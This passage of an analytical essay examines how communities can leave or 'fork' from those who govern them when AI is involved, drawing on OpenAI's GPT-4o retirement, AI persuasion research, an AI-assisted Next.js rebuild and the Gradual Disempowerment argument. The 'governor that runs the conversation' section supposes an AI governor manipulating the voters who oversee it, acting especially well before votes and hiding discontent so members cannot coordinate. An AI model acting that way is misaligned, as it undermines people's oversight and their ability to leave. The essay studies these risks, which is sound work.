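On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from the choices it offered most ChatGPT users. Users who objected could leave, but they could not fork the model. Many complained at once, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they were fond of its manner and felt they had lost a companion. Many threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

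In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI was the governing body in this dispute, and the difference between the two outcomes fits the dependence condition. In August 2025 the company had annoyed many customers at once, during the launch of an important product. Six months later it could measure how few of them still used the old model. The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, since it seems to count all users and only subscribers had the choice, but it is the relevant figure for what OpenAI stood to lose.

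Of hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is still several hundred thousand people, more than enough for a community. They could have raised money, rented computers and kept GPT-4o running if they had the weights, but OpenAI had never published them. Users could save their old conversations and give them to another company's model, which might imitate GPT-4o, and developers could still rent a version from OpenAI for the time being. Otherwise, they could only leave. OpenAI's employees had far more leverage in November 2023, because the company could not have replaced most of its staff within a week.

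This case can't show that open weights would have changed OpenAI's decision. The company might have been happy to let someone else serve its most attached customers, as Elastic was with Amazon. Whether or not open weights restrained the company, they would have protected those customers.

### A governor that runs the conversation

People who want to leave together first have to find each other, and many would do so in discussions that the AI governor moderates. In the community of 1,000 described earlier, 600 members would gain by leaving together, but each should leave only if she expects at least 225 others to join her. A bot that writes the weekly summary of discussions could truthfully report that "some members" are unhappy, and all 600 might stay because the summary doesn't show them that enough others would leave too.

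The bot can do this unintentionally. If it is instructed to keep discussions calm, it may move angry posts to a quieter page, which makes it harder for people to learn how many others are angry.

Chandra and colleagues say the central open problem for their design is that the agent might manipulate the voters who govern it. Older mechanisms of this kind helped people decide whether to pay for something like a bridge, but an AI agent can talk to the people voting on it. It can also behave especially well before a vote, since voters judge it partly by its record.

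Experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds. The largest to date is probably Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The models changed opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

That doesn't yet show that an AI governor could prevent a fork. The participants were talking to a chatbot about public policy, usually for a few minutes, and had no community to lose. The study didn't measure whether anyone joined or abandoned a group. Members of a real community can also compare notes, and may stop trusting a bot that tells them different things. On the other hand, a governor with an administrator's powers can decide who sees what without having to persuade anybody, and an experiment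 on persuasion doesn't test that.

The same position would let a bot make leaving easier. It could run a pledge like the one described earlier and keep it secret until 500 people had signed. Members would have to trust it with the names, so they might prefer a different bot. A simpler precaution is to keep a list of members' addresses somewhere the governor doesn't control.

### Cheaper forks and less useful members

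AI is making it cheaper to replace the software that a community runs on. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (February 2026), the internet company Cloudflare describes how one engineer directed an AI model to rewrite most of Next.js, a popular set of tools for building websites. Vercel, a competitor of Cloudflare, maintains Next.js. The rewrite took about a week and cost roughly $1,100 in model charges.

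This is Cloudflare's own account, and the cost leaves out the engineer's salary. The model could also use Next.js's public documentation and tests, which took other people years to write. Vercel soon reported several security flaws in the new version. Even so, Cloudflare had rebuilt a competitor's product for a sum many communities could afford. Next.js was already open source, so Cloudflare could have forked it, but a group without a licence to copy its community's software could use the same method.

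Cheaper software lowers the cost of moving, but that cost is only part of what keeps people from leaving a community. In the earlier example, a group of 600 would tolerate a charge of up to 35 each. If AI cut the cost of moving from 10 to 2, the limit would fall to 27. If moving became free, the limit would still be 25, because leaving would still separate the group from the 400 people who stay behind.

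AI may also make members less useful to those who govern them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the general argument that governments and companies have had to take some notice of ordinary people because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. People could keep the right to vote or to leave but have little influence through either.

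The dues dispute shows how this would weaken a fork threat. Suppose each member pays $50 a year and does $30 worth of unpaid work, such as answering questions and removing spam. The board wants to raise the dues by $10.

| What the board loses with each member | Departures that make the increase a mistake |
|---|---|
| $50 in old dues and $30 in work | 112 or more |
| $50 in old dues, because AI does the work | 167 or more |
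| Nothing, because the community has another source of income | No number is enough |

In many communities, software already removes spam that volunteers used to remove. Kulveit and colleagues fear that in whole societies, governing bodies will make fewer concessions as AI takes over members' work. They support this forecast by argument, and nobody has yet shown that it happens. A researcher could look for the effect by comparing how similar communities respond to complaints before and after they replace volunteer moderators with AI.

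The main reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) is that people don't have to be useful to stay in control. A retired shareholder does no work for a company and still has a vote. If people own AI systems that faithfully serve them, those systems could warn them that they are losing influence and help them protect their rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because those rights depend on courts, parliaments and markets, and they expect all of these institutions to rely less on people too.

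Members are best protected where their rights don't depend on anyone's goodwill. In a DAO with a "ragequit" function, a member can leave with her share of the treasury even if the others have no use for her, because a program pays her. A volunteer on an ordinary forum has no such claim. AI may soon let her and her friends build a copy of the forum in a weekend, but it could also give the board less reason to mind if they do.
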